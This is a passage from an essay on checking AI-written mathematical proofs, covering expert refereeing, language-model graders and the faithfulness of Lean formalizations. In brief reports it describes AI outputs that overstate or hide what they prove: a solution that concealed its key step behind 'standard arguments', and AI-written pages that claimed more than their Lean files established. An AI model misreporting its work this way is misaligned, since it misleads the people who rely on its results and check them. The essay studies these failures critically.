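The referees agreed closely on correctness in June. The editors' summaries describe open disagreement over the grade for only two of the 39 solutions, and they describe no disagreement over whether a solution should pass. For one solution, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another chose "minor revisions", which are both passing grades. For the other, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, which are both failing grades.

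This is encouraging, but even if the summaries mention every such split, seeing none in 39 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The cases weren't fully independent either, because the same few people graded all the solutions to a problem. They also worked in the same place and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, though they were told to make their own judgments.

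On style they agreed less. Different referees picked different solutions to problem 7 as the closest to how a mathematician would write.

Experts make mistakes, as the faulty FrontierMath problems showed, so the referees could still have agreed on a wrong verdict. First Proof's referees could compare each solution with a human proof that another expert had already checked, which they couldn't do for an open problem. Poor writing also makes errors easier to miss. One referee who found no mathematical fault in UCLA's proof for problem 6 warned that it was quite difficult to check line by line.

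Using several referees helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each reviewer's score has an error with variance s², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation c. The average score from n reviewers then has an error variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)c) ÷ n

With a correlation of 0.2, two reviewers bring the variance down to 0.6s². With a correlation of 0.6, eight reviewers only bring it down to 0.65s², so the panel of eight is slightly worse than the panel of two.

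The correlations in this example are invented, but something similar happens in practice. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared up to eight AI reviewers with human reviewers on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A single AI reviewer agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But the AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors, and all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. They also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses humans had raised. Reviewing a machine-learning paper depends more on taste than checking a proof does, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, they are a good reason to value a second human opinion more than a second AI one.

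### Too few referees

If all 30 referees worked both days in June, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution and three and a half days per proof that passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117. By October the price had fallen to $36 for GPT-6 Astra, but First Proof again needed 30 referees for two days.

Grading the answers costs far more than generating them, even if nobody pays the full amount. First Proof gives each referee what it calls modest research funding. At an illustrative rate of $200 a day, a day and a half of refereeing would cost $300, while GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost $3.60 each.

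Expert review is limited by the supply of referees as well as by money. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees per problem, and for some problems very few people are qualified. One referee said that only the limited number of experts in the area could understand ProofCouncil's proof for problem 10. In a field that small, the person who set the problem may end up grading the answers, as seems to have happened with problem 2.

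New problems are also scarce. Abouzaid, Blumberg and their co-authors estimated that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable ones a year. The contributors of problem 6 had worked on theirs for four or five months. Once First Proof publishes a problem with its solution, nobody can use it again as an unseen test.

This is why each batch has only ten problems, which makes the results noisy. Suppose that in October ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as GPT-6 Astra and two more. If the two systems were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each extra problem, then one or the other would solve both extra problems half the time. The gap between nine and seven is therefore weak evidence by itself that the harness helps.

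Outside benchmarks, the shortage is worse. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems in number theory, describes an "avalanche of mathematical claims" and warns that validation is becoming a central bottleneck. Its remedy is an evaluation pipeline in which AI helps assess proofs.

### Making expert time go further

Negative scoring is the remedy that takes the least effort, because referees spend no time on problems a system leaves unanswered. It works only if the system can to some extent detect when its answers are wrong. The results for Humanize are discouraging, since it submitted proofs with major errors despite the penalty.

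Another idea is to show referees where to look. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, built a platform that splits a manuscript into its lemmas and theorems and records which depend on which. If a reviewing model finds an error in a lemma, the platform marks every result that relies on it, even those whose own arguments are sound. A referee could then check the doubtful lemma first and, if it is false, skip the rest of the proof.

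This saves time only when the model flags the right places as doubtful. Jiang and colleagues also ran their proof-writing system, Ansatz, on the ten problems from June and recorded a pass on all of them, counting a partial answer to problem 3 as a pass. A model made those assessments, which the researchers distinguish from expert validation.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) used models to judge attempts at 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Because the judges may share errors, it recommends that experts check a sample of the attempts without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample should include attempts that every judge passed, attempts that every judge failed and attempts on which the judges disagreed.

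Suppose the model judges unanimously pass 200 proofs, and experts read 30 of them chosen at random. If the experts find errors in three, the estimated share of proofs with errors is 10%, with a standard error of about 5 points. At a day and a half per proof, reading the sample takes 45 working days, compared with 300 for the whole set. The sample gives a usable estimate for all 200 proofs, but anyone who wants to rely on one of the 170 unread proofs still needs somebody to read it.

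## The case for grading by language models

Reading takes up most of the time in expert review. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each solution in June, while a language model can grade an olympiad proof for between a fraction of a cent and 16 cents. A model can grade a proof written in ordinary English, without anyone translating it into Lean first, and can accept an approach that nobody anticipated. Supporters of model grading want models to do some or all of the referees' work. Whether they can depends mostly on how many wrong proofs they pass.

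### How a model grades a proof

Problem 1 of the 2025 United States olympiad (USAMO) takes two positive whole numbers, k and d. The solver must prove that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. For k = 2 this is easy, because

n² = (n − 1)/2 × 2n + n

so the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n. For n = 7, the number 49 in base 14 has the digits 3 and 7. Both digits grow with n, so they eventually pass any d. The full proof has to do the same for every k.

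Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use this problem to show what a grader receives. In their "full" setting it gets the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme, which here awards one point for a first formula for the digits. In the "blind" setting it gets only the problem and the candidate proof. The grader then works roughly as follows:

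1. It reads its instructions, which explain what counts as a serious error and what it can overlook.
2. It goes through the candidate proof looking for false claims, missing cases and unjustified steps. A reference solution helps it see which steps are hard. Without one, it has to work that out itself.
3. It decides how much each error matters. Skipped algebra may cost nothing, while a gap in the main step can sink the proof.
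4. It gives a score, usually from 0 to 7 for olympiad problems, or a simple pass or fail.

The grading instructions usually allow a different approach from the reference solution, which is not meant to be an answer key. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) goes further by grouping the known solutions by approach and writing a separate marking scheme for each group.

Most of this design dates from 2025, when ProofGrader combined a strong model with reference solutions and marking schemes. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad solutions with expert grades. Google DeepMind found that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading, although it had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

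### Asking more than once

A model may score the same proof differently each time, so the simplest improvement is to grade it several times and average the results. On 90 proofs with human grades, *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* found that a single grade from NVIDIA's Nemotron had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grade, where 1 is perfect. Averaging five grades raised the correlation to 0.73, and adding grades from Gemini raised it above 0.8.

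If passing a wrong proof is worse than failing a right one, the grader can check each proof several times and accept it only if every check passes it. Suppose each check passes a wrong proof with probability a and fails a right one with probability r, and the checks are independent. Then all n checks pass a wrong proof with probability aⁿ and a right one with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.05, going from one check to eight lowers false acceptance from 50% to 0.4% but raises false rejection from 5% to 34%.

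*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used its Nemotron model to grade proofs. In development tests, one version of the model checked each proof 64 times. The system accepted a proof only if at least 60 checks gave a readable score and all the readable scores were full marks. NVIDIA's official entry to the 2026 IMO used 16 checks, eight from each of two specially trained versions. The entry scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold.

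Moshkov and colleagues also tested looser rules on 300 proofs:

| Full marks required | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 checks | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting 81% of correct proofs is tolerable here, unlike in an exam, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, and the system can revise it or still submit it at the end.

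The 1.1% offers limited reassurance, because a jury of three other language models decided which proofs were right. The official IMO graders gave the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 only one point each, while Nemotron's own checks and the jury had both rated them higher. One of the 300 proofs got full marks in all 24 checks by three versions of Nemotron, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. If each check had been an independent coin toss, that would happen about once in 17 million tries. The versions evidently make some of the same mistakes, and more votes from the same models won't correct them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports the same problem with majority votes in general grading tasks.

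Unanimity is also not enough when right answers are very rare. *UQ: Assessing Language Models on Unsolved Questions* (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Its validators used language models to check each answer's facts, logic and correctness repeatedly, then combined the results by a unanimous vote. The best model's answers passed on only 15% of the questions. When people examined 91 answers that had passed, they could confirm only 10.

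### Checking a proof in pieces

A grader can lose track of what the author has shown at many points in a long proof. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the proof into separate statements, as Lean does, but keeping the text in English. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument, and records which blocks rely on which. The model then checks each block, assuming that the blocks supporting it are correct. A final step separates serious errors from typos and gives a verdict. The process can run several times, and a single serious objection in any run is enough to reject the proof.

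Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader could easily miss the change. The rewritten version gives the checker the earlier result right next to the argument that misuses it.

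They tested the method on three collections:

- **Competition problems.** On 200 AI-written proofs, eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization and eight runs of an ordinary grader each found about 90% of the wrong steps. Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps.
- **Research papers.** The second collection has 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' own authors later corrected. Pseudo-Formalization found more of them, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.
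- **First Proof.** On 16 solutions from June, with the referee reports as the standard, one run found 66% of the 24 errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary grader. About 77% of its objections were ones that the referees had also made.

The first two tests mostly used GPT-5.4 mini, and the third used GPT-5.5. The First Proof result is the most relevant to research, but the difference is about three errors.

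Rewriting seems to help even without the separate checks. When the model graded the rewritten competition proofs in one pass, it still did better than on the originals. This is plausible because rewriting a proof requires stating what each step assumes. However, while rewriting, the model may repair a gap without flagging it or introduce a new one. Barkallah and colleagues compare the two versions and patch any differences, but they also rely on a model for that comparison.

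*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports better results on a smaller test. Its step-by-step grader caught all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of 11 valid ones, while GPT-5.4 missed the planted flaws when it read each proof whole. With only 10 invalid proofs tested, the result is still compatible with a grader that accepts up to about 26% of invalid proofs.

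### Making the grader defend each grade

Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, which is based on the idea that judging a suggested grade is easier than coming up with one. A model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a grade looks, from 1 to 5, and MABGrader converts this rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

These ratings are noisy, so MABGrader has to decide which grades deserve another look. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. MABGrader looks at every grade once, and from then on picks the grade with the highest value of

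average rating + c × √(2 ln t ÷ N)

Here t is the round and N is the number of times the judge has already rated that grade. The constant c, set to 0.25, controls how much MABGrader favours grades it has rarely examined. Suppose that after nine rounds, grade 4 has two ratings with an average of 0.875, and grade 7 has one rating of 0.75. In round 10 their values are:

grade 4: 0.875 + 0.25 × √(2 ln 10 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.25

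grade 7: 0.75 + 0.25 × √(2 ln 10 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.29

MABGrader therefore evaluates grade 7 again, although grade 4 has the better average. This concentrates the justifications on plausible grades instead of dividing them equally among all eight. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the justifications and the ratings both refer to them.

### Cheap graders with a reference solution

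The best evidence for model graders comes from tests where they have a correct proof to consult. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared cheap open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

| Grader | Agreement with human pass/fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
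|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Failing everything | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The best cheap graders did about as well as the expensive ones for 1% to 10% of the cost. The sample is too small to rank the best graders, but it rules out a large advantage for the expensive models. A third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, was measurably worse. The expensive models matched the order of the human scores slightly better, so they may still be worth the money when partial credit matters.

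Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 solutions. A majority vote had a false acceptance rate of about 16% and a false rejection rate of 9%. Requiring all three to pass a proof lowered the false acceptance rate to about 7% but raised the false rejection rate to about 22%. Even under this strict rule, the human graders had failed one in seven of the proofs that passed.

Other tests with a reference look even better. A panel of IMO medallists re-marked 50 proofs for *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) and agreed with the automated grader's pass/fail decision on 48. The medallists accepted all 36 proofs that the grader passed, as well as two that it failed.

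In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) report that their grader was over 90% accurate on 100 proofs in theoretical computer science, half of them correct. It calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times and passes a proof if at least three calls approve it. They describe the proofs as held out but also seem to have used them to tune the grader's instructions, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

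These results make a good case for using cheap graders on homework, competitions and benchmarks with known solutions. They are much weaker evidence for using them on new theorems, which have no reference solution. Grayzel makes the same point, and cites a separate study in which cheap models without a reference trailed the best ones by about 10% in accuracy.

### A thousand hours of expert grading

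The largest comparison with experts is less favourable. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 272 mathematics problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. The models were DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's solutions and a third settled disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

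Seven models graded the same proofs: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but partly because its wrong rejections offset some of its wrong acceptances. It failed 12.3% of the correct proofs and passed 39.6% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% overall and had the lowest false acceptance rate, 38.0%. From these figures, its false rejection rate was about 9%, and about one in six of the proofs it passed was incorrect.

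If only 10% of the proofs had been right, as can easily happen with research problems, and the grader's error rates had stayed the same, only 21% of the proofs it passed would have been right.

The graders were too lenient in some subjects and too strict in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think these graders marked answers down for leaving out standard steps that an expert would not require. A single correction for leniency would therefore make scores less accurate in some subjects.

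They also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect, but the test is weak evidence for that.

 The experts graded only with the first scheme. A model that followed the stricter scheme perfectly should have agreed with them less.

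### Errors planted on purpose

Trojan-Bench, from Ospanov and colleagues, tests whether graders notice particular mistakes. The team altered the reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to produce 48 candidate proofs, nearly all with planted errors. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded every proof from 0 to 7. Their scores matched on 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

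None of the 20 models matched that. With the reference and marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, reaching 0.66 with a majority vote of 16 grades. In single attempts, GPT-5 averaged 0.56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.51 in its better configuration, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.47. GPT-4o, a much older model, reached only 0.06. In the blind setting, no model scored above 0.53.

MABGrader brought the two weaker graders closer to the best one but didn't improve the best one itself. Compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66.

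The gap between 0.66 and 0.76 is less certain than it looks, because it rests on 48 proofs of six problems. The test may also be unusually hard for graders given a reference, because each wrong proof is a lightly edited copy of the right one. A grader that mistakes similarity for correctness will do badly on these proofs, but might do better on wrong proofs that take a different approach.

### What sways a grader

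Leniency is the best-documented bias, but it depends on the set-up. On Trojan-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers more than one point too high with the reference and about half a point too low without it. Several small models agreed better with the experts without the reference. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference and made things up.

Formatting can also affect the grades that models give. In general grading tasks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with identical content, one plain and one with headings and other formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The measured effect is smaller for proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with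 more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16, which would explain roughly 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. The study also found almost no sign that models favoured proofs written by models from their own family.

The effect of persuasive writing on a model's grades is harder to measure than the effect of typesetting. The experts' comments in QEDBench suggest that there is one, since the experts penalised missing assumptions and broken logic in proofs that the models rewarded for a convincing structure. The ChatGPT solution in First Proof that hid its crucial step behind "standard arguments" is the sort of proof that such models would overrate.

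### Have newer models fixed this?

One objection to QEDBench is that its best grader is about a year old, and there is some evidence that newer models grade better. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* found that Gemini 2.5 scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 did, often because it awarded partial credit where Gemini 3.1 gave none. The human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1's.

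*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger test. Experts labelled 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and models judged them without a reference. GPT-5.2 accepted 35% of the invalid proofs, and GPT-5.5 accepted 27%. GPT-5.5 also rejected fewer of the valid ones. But a recent model can still be a very lenient grader. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, about the same as the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B.

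Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so these rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample. But a correct verdict didn't always mean that the model had found the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' well enough.

In November, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* tested the newest graders with published results, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 137 proofs in research-level number theory. The models could mark a proof "correct", "partial" or "major issues". They agreed with the human verdict 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed most often, at 74%.

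The researchers then gave the models summaries of each proof and its supporting code, along with a list of conflicts between the two. This made the models stricter without making them more accurate overall. They called fewer flawed proofs correct, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28% to 36%. The human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either, since each part had only one reviewer, who had access to AI-written summaries.

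The next table puts the main results in the same terms. Some of the rates are derived from other figures in the studies, and the proofs differ too much between rows to rank the graders.

| Study | Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% |
| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |
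| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 27% | 21% |
| Grayzel | Three cheap models, unanimous, with reference | 7% | 22% |
| *Ramanujan Challenge Results* | Three newest models, pooled | 12% | 28% |

Newer models and stricter procedures have reduced false acceptance, but partly by rejecting more correct proofs. Training a model to grade may work better than giving it instructions. Kong and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight gradings. This method outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs not used in training.

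None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 as graders. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October and may well be a much better grader than GPT-5.5. For now, a model grader without a reference looks good enough to sort proofs for human readers and to send flawed ones back for revision, but not to certify a new theorem.

### An experiment that would settle it

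Supporters and sceptics mostly cite different tests. The favourable results tend to come from olympiad problems with a reference solution, and the unfavourable ones from harder proofs, often without one. A fair test would use the same proofs throughout and change one condition at a time.

A test of language-model graders would start with new research problems that have no published solutions. The strongest current models would write the proofs, and the organisers would keep all of them instead of selecting the hard cases. At least two experts would judge each proof without seeing any model's verdict, and would mark the first fatal error. Old, new, cheap and expensive graders would then judge every proof with and without the reference solution. Each grader would try a single reading, repeated votes and separate checks of each step, all at the same cost.

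The number of wrong proofs matters most. To show with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate is below 1%, a grader would have to reject all of about 300 wrong proofs. Refereeing those 300 alone would take 450 working days at First Proof's pace of a day and a half per solution.

Lean could reduce the amount of expert reading needed to test a language model as a grader of proofs. Researchers could take theorems with formal proofs, write the proofs out in English, change one step in each to a false claim, and prove in Lean that the claim is false. They would then not have to rely on a referee's judgment about that step. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make naturally, so the test would still need some proofs that experts had read.

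There would be a strong case for using the best graders in place of a first referee if, without a reference, they kept false acceptance below 1% and still passed most correct proofs. If they needed a reference to do this, they would still be useful for marking exams and benchmarks, but new theorems would need Lean or a human reader.

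## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean can replace a human reader only if the theorem it checks is the one that was meant. Its kernel confirms that a proof fits a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same as the English original. Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it does. In his November post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a translation can go wrong, using a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

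In English, his version is that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and someone would soon look into why none could be found. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author had required a, b and c to be positive but had written "n is a multiple of 4" instead of "n is at least 3". That statement is true, but it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat could prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it established the full theorem, as Wiles's proof does.

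### Four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions for any claim that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can largely answer the last three questions. Anyone with a big enough computer can compile the code, comparator and `#print axioms` catch most ways of proving something else, and the extra kernels that de Moura announced in October make a kernel bug much less likely to matter. But answering the first question requires a reader who understands both Lean and the mathematics. The Lean Language Reference likewise distinguishes whether a statement has a proof from whether it is the intended statement.

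Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind pages that instances of an AI model wrote for the website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that their pages ruled out. The most common problem was the first on Buzzard's list, with 13 statements on the pages claiming more than the files proved. Running more kernels would not have found these 13 statements. AI agents carried out this small audit on AI-written work, so the exact count may be off.

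### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers is a much bigger case. Benjamin Friedman writes on Proofs and Prompts that the models worked for an average of three hours on each result. He is troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, partly because many of the papers came with Lean code.

Buzzard puts the share with Lean code at around 45%, although the 290 theorems he counts later in the post would make it 40%. For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement already.

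OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers might infer this from "comes with Lean code". Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. He says that for many of the other papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he has no reason to expect failures.

Three papers have been retracted since the release, all without Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the Lean code works. About 60% of the papers have no Lean code, so if retractions were random, all three would fall in that group about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Buzzard blames "a sign error", and if all three papers share the same error, the retractions are closer to a single event and the evidence is weaker still.

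### Statements that run to thousands of lines

A correct formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers, and human experts have carefully checked those definitions. Other theorems need definitions that no expert has checked.

The classification of finite simple groups is the best example. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and the simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down into smaller groups. The theorem lists all the finite ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof. The formal statement is in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and that file imports over 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of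 which Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code had defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, incorrectly, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it.

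However, a proof protects against only some mistakes, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines. If an entry on the list were too broad and covered groups it shouldn't, or if the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would become easier to prove and the proof could still go through.

An unproved conjecture lacks even this evidence. In November, the proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If an AI system proved that statement surprisingly quickly, those lines would be the first place to look for a mistake.

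### Testing a translation by implication

*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for much of the comparison. It starts with a trusted formal version of the theorem and derives "shadows" from it, smaller theorems that each follow from the original and together imply it. A new translation passes if it compiles, implies every shadow, and follows from all the shadows together.

Suppose the theorem is "if 6 divides n, then 2 and 3 both divide n". One shadow is "if 6 divides n, then 2 divides n", and the other is the same with 3. Four possible translations would do as follows:

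| Translation | Implies the shadow for 2 | Implies the shadow for 3 | Follows from the shadows | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 6 divides n, then 2 and 3 divide n | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| If 6 divides n, then 2 divides n | Yes | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| If 6 divides n and n > 100, then 2 and 3 divide n | No | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| If 6 divides n, then 2 and 3 divide n, and 36 divides n² | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 |

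All four translations are true, so Lean would accept a correct proof of any of them. Only the one in the top row passes the test. The partial score gives a translation up to half a point for the share of shadows it implies, and half a point if it follows from the shadows.

In ordinary logic, any true theorem implies any other, because you can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. The test avoids this problem by using short proofs written in advance, so no new argument can be added. In 77% of cases, a single Lean command is enough. However, a correct translation in an unusual form may fail because the prepared proof doesn't fit it. To reduce this risk, Han and colleagues vary the prepared proofs and, if necessary, ask a language model to write a proof that connects the two forms.

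The benchmark has 178 theorems at postgraduate or research level. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with extra tools for Lean, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of them but passed the test for only 11.2%. More than four in five of the answers that compiled therefore failed the test.

On outputs from six AI-agent set-ups, the test matched the experts' verdicts 98.8% of the time, while checking only whether the output compiled matched them 17.8% of the time. An older test called BEq+, which checks whether a translation can be proved equivalent to one fixed reference statement, matched them 80.6% of the time. If the experts approved nothing that failed to compile, they must have rejected at least 82% of the outputs, so a test that rejected everything would have matched them more often than BEq+ did.

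The new test is much better, but it depends on the trusted version being right. Five mathematicians reviewed the benchmark, and Han and colleagues still had to withdraw one problem because its reference statement contained an error. A new theorem has no trusted version. If experts wrote one, they could ask the AI system to prove that version and use comparator to confirm that it did. ShadowBench is therefore useful for finding out which systems translate well, but it can't certify the translation of a new result.

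### Translating whole textbooks

Most of mathematics has no trusted formal version. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and tested how well models translated them into Lean. The best results were 9.8% correct for theorems and other statements and 16.7% for definitions. The best result was 2.6% on about 700 items that rest on the longest chains of earlier definitions.

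These figures come from fairly small open-weight models, and the strongest current models would probably do much better. Faithfulness was also judged by a model, which was right about only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions in a hand-labelled set. But the results show that writing translations that compile and writing faithful ones are separate skills. Kimina, a model built for this kind of translation, had the highest compile rate of any system on statements, at 27.3%, but the judge called only 8.4% of those translations faithful. ReForm had a lower compile rate, at 19.0%, but the judge called 48.4% of its translations faithful.

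*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks. One looked at a book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. These complaints are about individual books, so they don't establish how good the rest are. But Meta relied mainly on other AI models to check that the formal statements matched the books, and those models evidently missed many errors.

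*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such checkers miss. One example is a theorem about a vector space from a linear algebra textbook, whose author explains earlier in the book that the scalars can be either real or complex numbers. A Lean version in the benchmark ProofNet covered only the complex numbers. The mistake can't be seen from the theorem alone, and the benchmark's makers published the version as correct before other experts caught it.

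Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called FaithAlign from 460 pairs of informal and formal text, 296 of them with at least one defect. A model has to link each informal phrase to the matching piece of Lean code and say whether the two agree. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% on a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with more than one defect. These figures imply a rate of about 71% for items with a single defect.

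Models also rarely identify cases where they lack the information to judge. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text for 146 items, which left 85 of them impossible to decide. The best model identified only 28.2% of those 85.

Human checking is slow, though. Four annotators spent about eight person-months on the benchmark, which works out at two or three hours per item.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

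Bastounis and colleagues also worry that, even if the formal statement is faithful, the formal proof may have little to do with the written proof it accompanies.

They start with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The task is to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and claims that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation,

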